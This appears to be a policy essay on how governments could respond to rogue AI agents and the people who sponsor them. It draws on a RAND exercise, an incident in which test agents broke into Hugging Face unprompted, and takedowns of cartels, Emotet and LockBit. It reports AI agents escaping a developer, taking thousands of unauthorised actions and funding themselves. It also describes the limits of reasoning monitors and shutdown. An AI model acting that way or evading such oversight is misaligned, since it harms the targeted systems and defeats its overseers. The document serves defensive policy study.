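METR returned to the question in a 2026 study of rogue deployments, which are AI agents that run inside an AI company without its permission. According to Daily AI Bites' *METR Study*, METR expected these deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

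### Who is attacking?

Pursuers may not know at first that their opponent is an AI acting alone. RAND, an American research organization, ran an exercise on this problem with four groups, starting in spring 2025. Each group spent two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the results.

The exercise began after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. The players found that the best response to one culprit would rule out the best response to another. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to mobilize against further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would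 want to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI could spread.

A wrong guess could therefore be worse than a slow response. A government that prepared for war with China would find it very hard to get China's help against an AI a week later. The players looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

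In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. All four groups wanted to strike back but did not know how. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Part of that pessimism came from the scenario, which gave the AI a week to spread. The players were also giving opinions, not testing a real defense. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

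The Hugging Face incident later showed that attribution was a real problem. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it announced it publicly. The company suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. In fact, the agents came from a developer's own safety tests, and no human had told them to attack. The two companies settled the matter within days by comparing evidence, which rival governments might not do in a crisis.

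### Shutting it down

The most direct answer to fast copying is a fast shutdown. With this in mind, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27 the responders let the tests continue because they saw no need to stop them, but the new rule would require them to justify continuing.

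Software can still do a lot in an hour. According to Dubach, the first action that Hugging Face recovered was on July 9, and the agents lost access on July 13. They took more than 17,000 actions over those five days, or at least 140 an hour. OpenAI is therefore building tools to stop all tests of a given kind at once, and a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. It has also cut many of its research computers off from the internet, and in August it said that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold while it checked its safeguards.

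OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the test favored the monitors because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the same incident. The next group of agents may behave differently. The monitors also cover only the computers that OpenAI controls, so they could stop an AI before it escaped but not afterward.

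Shutdown is much less advanced outside a developer's own systems. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to switch off only the affected vehicles, robots and infrastructure, but they rated the government's ability to do so as poor. The government would need to know which machines were in use and reach the companies that made or ran them, including some abroad. A compromised machine might also ignore a command to stop, so some players wanted physical switches built in. Those switches raised concerns about security and civil rights, because anyone who gained control of them could turn off much more than a rogue AI.

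*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options a government could try if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe: specialized AI tools, a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. None is reliable, and each could do great damage. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

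Specialized AI tools would hunt the rogue AI through the networks it had entered. They come closest to a find-fix-finish campaign and could work at the rogue AI's speed. But to follow it, they would have to spread widely and act with little supervision, so a government might end up with another AI it could not control. Even tools that stayed under control could damage the systems they searched.

A global internet shutdown would be meant to cut the copies off from one another and from their money, but the internet has no central switch. Its traffic runs through many cables and networks under different owners and governments, and much of it can take another route when one fails. Even a successful shutdown would leave each copy running on its own machine, able to reconnect later. It would also disrupt payments, hospitals and food supplies, and cut the communications that the pursuers needed.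 The players in RAND's exercise worried about losing those communications even without a deliberate shutdown.

The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth, which can damage electronics over a wide area without a blast on the ground. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away. Destroying every computer that holds a copy of the model would take far more damage than that, and a government that tried it would also have to accept losing power grids that people depend on to live. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of an attack and retaliate. A copy on a disconnected drive in a shielded room could survive all of this.

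## Would it work against the people behind a rogue AI?

Arresting a rogue AI's sponsor could stop the AI if it still depends on that person for money and computers. Whether somebody else then takes over depends largely on the sponsor's motive. People who sponsor an AI for profit would probably have successors, while a small group acting from conviction might collapse without its founder. If the sponsor is a state, hunting its officials could start a war. The evidence comes from campaigns against drug cartels, cybercriminals and militants, which are only partly similar.

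### Cartel leaders and their successors

The Mexican government began a campaign against the heads of drug cartels in December 2006. In March 2009 it published a list of its 37 most wanted drug lords, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them. Drug-related killings rose sharply in the same years, and Mexicans argued over whether the captures had caused the increase.

Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, using the removal of 18 cartel leaders and 119 lieutenants, who each ran a cartel's business in one region. Governments often catch a leader where cartels are already fighting, so violence might have risen there anyway. To allow for this, the researchers compared each municipality where a capture or killing took place with a weighted average of unaffected municipalities whose homicides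 had followed the same trend until then. They measured cartel violence by deaths of men aged 15 to 39, because these most closely tracked the government's count of drug killings.

| Whom the government removed | Homicides of men aged 15–39, next six months | Other homicides, next six months |
|---|---|---|
| A leader | Up 36.5% | Up 34.0% |
| A lieutenant | Up 9.2% (could be chance) | Up 2.4% (could be chance) |

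The estimates for leaders depend on only 13 municipalities, and the true rise in cartel killings could be anywhere from about 7 to 75 percent. After six months, the increase in those municipalities was no longer clear, but in neighboring ones, homicides of people other than young men were about 30 percent higher in the second half of the year.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, used data on where each cartel operated and also found that homicides rose after captures. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* argues that the rise comes later, because a criminal group that loses its leader is weaker and less violent until groups break up and new ones form. The studies differ on timing, but none suggests that removing leaders reduced violence for long.

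Calderón and colleagues give several reasons for the violence. Lieutenants fight over the vacant post, and rival cartels attack while the group is weak. Local cells that no longer answer to anyone may also turn to kidnapping and extortion, much as Rigterink thinks militants attack more when their leaders lose control of them. Sponsors of an AI would have no ports or border crossings to fight over, so this part of the Mexican record may not apply to them.

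Like cartels, the people behind a rogue AI would probably have a supply of successors. Cartels recruit mainly with the promise of profit, so they have many potential leaders. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn’t reduce drug flows or violence* adds that removing a kingpin creates an opening for people inside and outside his group.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to deter such people with the threat of arrest. Suppose a criminal post pays $2 million a year, the candidate could otherwise earn $50,000, and he would count an arrest as a loss of $3 million. He will take the post unless the chance of arrest exceeds 65 percent a year ($1.95 million ÷ $3 million). If the police halve what the post pays, that threshold falls to about 32 percent, so halving the income roughly halves the risk he will accept.

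Enforcement can also raise the income that criminal groups fight over. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, whom Calderón and colleagues cite, found that drug seizures in Colombia pushed up cocaine prices and gave Mexican cartels more reason to fight over smuggling routes.

A rogue AI that makes money would offer a similar opening to anyone who could obtain a copy of it. But the people hunting its sponsor would have an advantage over the Mexican government if the sponsor held the only copies, because seizing them would leave a successor with nothing to run.

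### The killing of Héctor Guerrero

The United States has begun to treat some criminal leaders the way it treated al-Qaeda's. On June 12, 2026, President Donald Trump announced that an American strike had killed Héctor Guerrero, the accused leader of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. killed Tren de Aragua leader in airstrike*, 2026). Venezuela's information ministry gave a somewhat different account, saying he died during clashes with criminal groups (Martinez and Ward, *US strike kills leader of Venezuela’s Tren de Aragua gang*, 2026).

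Most forecasts matched what had happened in Mexico. In June a specialist who had written a book on the gang predicted that it would fragment, and argued that the real task was to dismantle the illegal businesses that sustain such leaders, according to Correo del Caroní's *Especialista advierte que Tren de Aragua se fragmentará* (2026). Gorriz (2026), in *El Tren de Aragua pierde a su fundador*, expected its cells to fight one another for trafficking routes across Latin America. The United States was offering rewards of up to $4 million and $3 million for two other leaders who were still free, according to 24horas' *Los líderes del Tren de Aragua que siguen libres* (2026).

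The gang evidently survived the strike. Pulzo's *Tren de Aragua se reacomoda en Bogotá y desata disputas* (2026) reports that by late November it had new bosses, internal disputes and turf wars, including fights with local gangs in Bogotá. This fits the forecasts, but we would need homicide figures and a comparison like the Mexican one to tell how much of the fighting the strike caused.

### What happened to Emotet and LockBit

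Police operations against cybercriminals are a closer technical parallel. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely, and its operators rented access to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* reported that the FBI had identified about 1.6 million infected computers and that Ukrainian police had arrested two people. In April, police used the captured servers to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines.

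Emotet returned in November, almost ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, installed Emotet on computers it had already infected. The new network was small at first, but a year later researchers were detecting hundreds of thousands of attacks a day, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*. The police had removed nearly every working copy, but to rebuild, the operators needed only the software and one ally with access to infected computers.

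A change in ordinary software may have hurt Emotet more than the police did. In July 2022 Microsoft blocked macros, small programs inside Word and Excel files, in documents from the internet. Emotet infections then fell sharply, according to the security company ESET's research blog (WeLiveSecurity, 2023). The operators tried other ways to infect computers, in smaller and smaller campaigns in March 2023, and then became inactive. ESET thinks they probably found no method that worked as well, though it could not rule out a pause or a change of owner.

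LockBit depended more on people. It supplied hackers, called affiliates, with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The affiliates carried out the attacks and kept 80 percent of the ransom. In 2023 LockBit accounted for a quarter of the victims listed on ransomware sites, more than twice as many as its nearest competitor, according to Computer Weekly.

On February 19, 2024, a task force led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized LockBit's administration system and the site where it published stolen data, and obtained its source code and records on 194 affiliates. Police made arrests in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, SC Magazine UK reported. They did not catch the leader, whom they named in May as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the United States also indicted him and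 offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. That fall the authorities announced further arrests, including that of a developer who had gone on vacation, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*.

LockBit had a new site within five days, but the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* says much of the site's content was padding, such as old victims and other groups' attacks. By May, LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent, and only 69 affiliates remained active. The group has not regained its position. RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page on a public tracking site, showed 18 posts in the 30 days to August 22, 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*, reports 1,073 victims worldwide that August, which puts LockBit's share at roughly 2 percent.

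Businesses have gained much less from LockBit's decline, because the ransomware trade did not depend on it, just as drug trafficking did not depend on any one kingpin. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that ransomware groups claimed 2,627 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, the most ever in one quarter. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity.

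Affiliates can move to another group. LockBit gained 20 of them in December 2023, about twice its usual monthly number, after police disrupted its rival ALPHV. Similarly, after police broke into the encrypted phone network EncroChat in 2020, many criminals who used it switched to a service called Sky ECC, according to *You Killed the Tool. Not the Problem* (Abu Nowar, 2026). By February 2021, police were monitoring about 70,000 people there too, so the move did not protect them for long.

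### Arrests, servers or reputation?

Arrests probably explain little of LockBit's early decline, because the leader was still free and the police had caught only a few of the people around him. Losing servers did more damage, but Emotet and LockBit both replaced theirs.

Damage to LockBit's reputation probably did the most to weaken the group. Affiliates who logged in after the takedown found a personal message from the police, and rumors soon spread that the leader was an informer. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* describes paranoia spreading to other ransomware groups. The police also published figures that made joining look like a poor investment. Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join and had apparently never received a ransom. Victims learned that LockBit often kept their data even after they paid, which gave future victims less reason to pay.

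According to Seals, the security company Trend Micro concluded that undermining LockBit's business had "a far more cumulative effect" than a technical takedown would have had. But Trend Micro's researchers had contributed an analysis to the operation, so they were judging a project they had helped with. LockBit's leader had also damaged his own standing, since two major criminal forums had banned him before the police acted. The police could not have embarrassed LockBit so badly without first seizing its servers, so the effects of the embarrassment and the seizure are hard to separate.

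The same approach could work against sponsors who rent out a rogue AI or recruit partners to run it. Pursuers might show customers that the AI stores their secrets or that the police can read their orders. The approach would do little against a sponsor who works alone and needs nobody's trust.

### Believers

Some sponsors might shelter an AI because they think it deserves freedom or expect it to improve the world. A group like that would probably be new, small and dependent on its founder. Price's findings suggest that such groups are the most likely to collapse when they lose a leader, especially if no one else can explain their beliefs. They would also have fewer potential successors than a cartel, because they would not have a high income to attract people who do not share those beliefs.

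Arresting the founder might not stop the followers. Jordan argues that a widely shared belief can outlast the person who preached it, and a trial could give the founder a larger audience. The followers might also look to the AI for guidance, and the arrest would then leave their source of authority in place. The AI could be in many places at once, unlike the leader of any militant group in Price's data.

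If an arrested founder changed his mind, he might help by asking his followers to hand over their copies of the AI, much as Abimael Guzmán called for peace talks from prison.

### Governments

If a state runs a rogue AI, or knowingly shelters one, the people responsible are its officials. The United Nations Charter generally forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Killing or seizing officials in their own country is an attack on their state, which can respond with its armed forces. Israel killed Ali Khamenei at the start of a war, and Iran replaced him in about nine days. A state could replace the director of an AI program at least as easily.

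A manhunt in another country becomes an invasion if that country's government hasn't consented to it. McCoy (2026), in *In killing gang leader, Trump brings war-on-terror tactics to Latin America*, notes that American forces had struck criminal groups on land only in countries that had authorized it. Mexico's president refused a similar request. A government is very unlikely to permit attacks on its own AI program.

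In the intermediate case, a state tolerates a sponsor without employing him. Pursuers can name him, freeze his assets and wait for him to travel, as they did with members of LockBit. They may not know how close he is to the authorities. Users of criminal forums speculated that LockBit's leader worked with Russia's security service, but Trend Micro could not confirm it. If the state is deeply involved, its rivals have to rely on sanctions, limits on chip exports and negotiation, all of which work slowly.

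### Arrest instead of killing

Most sponsors would live where police could arrest them. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, told McCoy that Guerrero was "a prime example of someone who should have been arrested and tried." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the strike by saying the United States had killed Guerrero "just like we would kill al-Qaeda or ISIS." Officials had justified earlier strikes on al-Qaeda as self-defense against future attacks, but Trump described this one as retribution. Retribution is an especially weak reason to kill a sponsor, because it does nothing to stop the AI.

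Arrest can also preserve information that a missile could destroy. A sponsor may know where the copies run, which accounts pay for them and what passwords protect them, and his computers may hold the same information. The LockBit investigators recovered more than 2,500 decryption keys that they could offer to victims, and they would have had none if they had wrecked the servers instead.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the suspect knew what he was doing. Existing laws against hacking, fraud and money laundering would probably cover many sponsors, but somebody who pays for an AI's computers may believe he is dealing with an ordinary customer. The owners of the 1.6 million computers infected by Emotet were victims, even though their machines had helped spread it. OpenAI's staff did not know for days that their agents had broken into Hugging Face. An AI could also rent computers under a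 stolen identity, which would lead investigators to the wrong person.

Suppose investigators find 10,000 people whose accounts or computers a rogue AI has used, and 50 of them are knowing sponsors. A screening program identifies 90 percent of the sponsors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It flags 45 sponsors and 199 innocent people, so more than four in five of the suspects are innocent. Police can question the suspects, examine their records and let most of them go, but a strike on the same list would kill the innocent people along with the sponsors.

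The American attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs show how a government can avoid facing such errors. McCoy reports that the attacks have killed more than 200 people. He also reports that officials often don't name the groups they accuse the targets of belonging to, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the accusations were true.

Arrest can be too slow, because getting a warrant or a foreign government's help may take weeks and an AI can move its copies in minutes. Arresting the sponsor first could also warn the AI, just as arresting Osama bin Laden's courier could have warned bin Laden. Where possible, the police should arrest the sponsor and seize the known computers at the same time. If the AI is already doing serious harm, they should start shutting it down at once.

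### When the AI no longer needs its sponsor

Abu Nowar advises analysts to ask what work a lost member did and how the group could still get it done, instead of looking for a replacement. His example is N3, a man Italian police arrested for his part in a drug network. N3 dealt with suppliers, moved drugs with his transport company and connected other members. Some of these relationships ended with his arrest, but others survived, and the network carried on in a different way.

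A sponsor might pay for an AI's computers, sign contracts in his own name and do physical jobs such as installing hardware. The AI could take over these tasks one by one. It might earn its own money, break into computers instead of renting them, and hire people who do not know what they are working for. Arresting those people would then run into the same problem as with the cartels, because the AI could pay others to replace them.

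There may be little time to arrest a rogue AI's sponsor before the AI can support itself. Suppose the AI needs $100,000 a month for computers, earns $20,000 of it and gets the rest from its sponsor. If its earnings grow by 15 percent a month, an arrest after six months would leave it with about $46,000 a month, enough for less than half of its computers. After twelve months it would earn about $107,000 a month and could pay for all of them without the sponsor.

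Police investigations have often taken much longer than that. LockBit had operated for about four years before the police took over its systems, and Emotet for more than six. A sponsor arrested that late could still tell investigators where the first copies ran and how he had paid for them, but the AI might have abandoned those computers and accounts long before.
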